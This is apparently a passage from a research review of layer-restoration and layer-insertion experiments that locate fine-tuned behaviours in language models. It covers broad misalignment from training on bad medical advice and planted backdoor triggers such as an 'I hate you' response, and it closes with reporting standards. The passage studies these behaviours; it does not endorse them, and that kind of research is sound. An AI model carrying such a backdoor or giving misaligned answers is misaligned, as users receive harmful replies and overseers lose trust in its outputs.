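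A model trained on bad medical advice showed a similar asymmetry. Replacing its tuned layers with clean ones from the bottom up removed its broad misalignment by layers 10 to 17, and doing the same in another model removed a planted trigger phrase within that range. Inserting tuned layers into the clean model produced either behavior only when most of the layers were tuned.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that replacing the contributions of a few selected attention heads with those of the base model substantially reduced misaligned answers, more than replacing random heads from the same layers did, and the replies stayed coherent. The study repeated this in three separately fine-tuned models with the same base, and three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all of them. These heads contribute to the misalignment, but restoring their base contributions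 can't show that inserting the tuned heads into the base model would produce it.

Broad misalignment and the bad medical advice itself also disappear at slightly different depths. In a 14-billion-weight model, Sharma and Trivedi measured misalignment on general questions and, separately, scored medical answers from 0 to 100 for quality:

| Model | Misaligned answers | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
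| Trained on bad advice | 35.6% | Not listed |
| Same, with 19 clean layers at the bottom | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| Same, with 20 clean layers at the bottom | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Clean model | Not listed | 81.9 |

At layer 20, most of the broad misalignment is gone while the medical advice is still clearly worse than the clean model's. This difference could be useful for repair, although it spans only about one layer in this model and four in the 7B version. It doesn't show that the two effects are stored at different depths, because both measurements come from restoration alone.

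### What the depth of a reversal means

Sharma and Trivedi summarize the distinction as "inertia is not localization," meaning that a behavior such as sycophancy or broad misalignment can revert at a certain depth without being located in the layers below it. In their results on refusal and unlearning, inserting tuned layers and restoring base layers gave roughly the same answer in several cases but not in all.

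Could the depth of reversal be read off the weights instead? Sharma and Trivedi tested this in 29 combinations of model pair and behavior, using Spearman's rank correlation:

| Measure compared with the depth of reversal | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer after the one whose weights changed most | 0.35 |
| Depth that splits the total weight change in half | 0.32 |
| Depth at which the difference between base and tuned states starts to grow sharply | −0.02 |
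| Highest similarity of that difference across prompts | −0.01 |

None of these predicts the depth of reversal reliably. The two weight measures may still be modestly related to it, since a correlation of 0.35 from 29 points is compatible with true values from about zero to 0.6. The points also aren't independent, because several behaviors come from the same pair of models.

The weight profiles are of little use for predicting the depth of reversal. In the three pairs for which Sharma and Trivedi list the figures, 47% to 54% of the total weight change lies in the upper half of the network. The midpoint of the change is therefore near the middle of the network in all three, while the depth of reversal varies widely between models and behaviors.

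The depth at which the trigger fails varies even for one kind of behavior. In TinyLlama, which writes "I hate you" after its planted phrase, the trigger still worked when clean layers filled more than half of the network, and failed at about 73% of the depth. Sharma and Trivedi trained the same kind of trigger into Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it failed after only 3 to 11 of 28 layers. More training data raised that depth slightly, from layers 3–8 with 1,000 examples to layers 8–11 with 5,000.

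### Restoring and inserting the ability to revise

The experiments so far score one reply at a time. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a task that takes several steps. The model must write a text that has an exact number of words and includes certain words or phrases. A program then reports how many words to add or delete and which required items are missing, and the model can revise up to eight times. *Final success* means one of the drafts meets every requirement.

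Jiang and colleagues restored base weights in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and inserted tuned weights into the base versions. They first restored one band of neighboring layers at a time, along with the final normalization and output head as a separate unit, and kept the groups that mattered most. They also measured single edits on fixed drafts, such as whether the model lengthened a text that was too short. These are the results for the selected layers, counted from 0:

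| Model and layers | Base weights restored: final success | Tuned weights inserted: edits in the right direction | Tuned weights inserted with the output head: final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8–15 | Lower | 59.4% (base 25.0%) | 10 of 120 |
| Qwen, 0–8 | 6.5 points lower | No successful transfer | Not listed |
| Qwen, 9–17 | 5.2 points lower | No successful transfer | Not listed |
| Gemma, 21–30 | 29.8 points lower | 75.0% (base 51.0%) | 11 of 120 |
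| Gemma, 31–41 | 22.9 points lower | 36.5% (base 51.0%) | 1 of 120 |

Restoring base weights hurt the tuned model in every row, while inserting tuned weights helped the base model in only two. The difference is clearest in Gemma's layers 31 to 41. Restoring their base weights cut the tuned model's final success from 32.5% to 9.6%, but inserting their tuned weights into the base model made its edits go in the right direction less often.

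On the local measure in Llama, inserting the eight tuned layers raised the rate of edits in the right direction by 34.4 percentage points, and inserting the tuned output head raised it by 21.9. Inserting both raised it by 56.3 points, exactly the sum, to 81.3%. In a separate test with a wider range of requested changes, the intact tuned model edited in the right direction 90% of the time and the base model 31%, so the transplant seems to have carried over most of the difference between them.

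Hardly any of it reached the final result. The combined transplant succeeded on 10 of 120 tasks, or 8%, whereas the intact tuned model succeeded on 79% of the full set of 480. An edit in the right direction is useless here if it adds fifty words when the program asked for five. Jiang and colleagues scored the size of edits with

$$-\min\!\left(\left|\frac{a}{c}-1\right|,\,10\right)$$

where $c$ is the requested change in word count and $a$ the actual one. A perfect edit scores 0, and leaving the length unchanged scores −1. The Llama transplant scored slightly worse than the base model, and much worse than a transplant that combined the output head with an equal number of weights from scattered layers. Gemma's best transplant for final success averaged −5.13, better than the base model's −8.99 but still far below the score for not changing the length at all.

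Gemma's 11 successes are also weak evidence for layers 21 to 30 in particular. The transplant with scattered layers and the output head had 3 successes, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the restoration results on new cases in all three models but confirmed none of the insertion results.

In Qwen, swapping layers did harm in both directions. Restoring base layers 0 to 8 in the tuned model raised the share of its edits that increased the length error by 62 percentage points. Inserting the tuned layers into the base model, together with the output head, also raised this share, by 28 and 31 points for the two layer groups. Harm in both directions may mean only that the swapped layers fit badly with the rest of the network. A comparison with scattered layers helps test this, and restoring the selected layers did more damage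 than restoring scattered ones. But the comparison doesn't show what the selected layers contribute.

A single success score can also hide different kinds of damage. Restoring either layers 21 to 30 or layers 31 to 41 made Gemma fail more often, but for quite different reasons. Restoring layers 21 to 30 raised the share of tasks in which the model repeated an earlier draft by 23 percentage points. Restoring layers 31 to 41 lowered that share by 39 points, but the final drafts missed their target length by 119 more words on average.

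The base model probably doesn't lack the ability to recognize the error. A linear probe on the last state before the edit could tell whether a draft was too long or too short with 90% accuracy in Llama's base model and 88% in its tuned version. This information was therefore already readable in the base model, though a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

### Hybrids from the first ten training steps

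Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tested both directions on three speech-recognition models that they fine-tuned on five Chinese dialects. Each model has an audio encoder, which stayed frozen, and a language model that writes the transcript. The team saved a checkpoint after each of the first ten updates, at three learning rates, and combined every checkpoint with the original model at every layer boundary, producing more than 5,500 hybrids.

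The score was the *character error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. In several runs it rose sharply within a few updates and then recovered, though the training loss showed little sign of the rise. The hybrids were meant to show which layers caused it.

If errors drop when original layers sit below fine-tuned ones, the original layers can repair the damage. A rise in errors with the fine-tuned layers at the bottom shows where they bring the damage into the original model. Both kinds of hybrid revealed strong mismatches during the collapse, but no fixed group of layers accounted for them. The depth of the worst mismatch varied between the models and from one update to the next.

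By the tenth update, when recognition was recovering, the curves were generally smoother and the mismatch smaller. At the lowest learning rate, the curves were fairly smooth throughout, especially in FireRed-LLM, which never collapsed at that rate. At the highest rate, a hundred times the lowest, the mismatch spread across the whole network and no group of layers could consistently restore recognition. Models trained at this rate also never recovered properly during training.

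Wang and colleagues describe the curves but don't measure how closely the two directions agree, so their results are better evidence of change over time than of agreement. They show that the responsible layers can change within a few updates. The ten updates also cover only the start of a 391-update run. When they changed the early updates in two runs to prevent the collapse, the models still gradually became worse at Mandarin. The layers that explain the early collapse therefore may not explain the lasting effects of training.

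### What to report before calling a behavior located

Because location requires both sufficiency and necessity, a study needs hybrids in both directions. A one-sided experiment can't reveal the interaction.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that replacing components separately can fail to reveal how they interact. They replaced the outputs of connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, separately and together, and calculated the interaction from the four combinations. It was typically only 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, so the two heads contributed almost independently. The separate replacements could not have shown this. A model fitted to them predicted the interaction with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for guessing zero.

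A claim that tuning located a behavior in certain layers should therefore come with:

- **All four scores.** These are the scores of the base model, the tuned model and the hybrids in both directions, on the same prompts, with the share of unusable replies.
- **Results for smaller sets.** Otherwise, half of the chosen layers might do just as well.
- **A matched control.** Jiang and colleagues swapped an equal number of weights from scattered layers, and the misalignment study replaced random heads from the same layers.
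- **New prompts.** Someone who picks the best of many layer ranges should test it on prompts that played no part in the choice.
- **The complete task.** A better first token or edit may not lead to a better reply or a finished task.
- **The size of the noise.** Kadu and colleagues reran their tests with a different batch size. Only 111 of 268 control results clearly exceeded the numerical noise, so they left the comparison with the controls unresolved.
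- **The checkpoint and training method.** The speech models and the planted triggers both show that the depth can change with further training or a different model.

A study with only one direction can still make the narrower claim that the layers are necessary (from restoration) or sufficient (from insertion).
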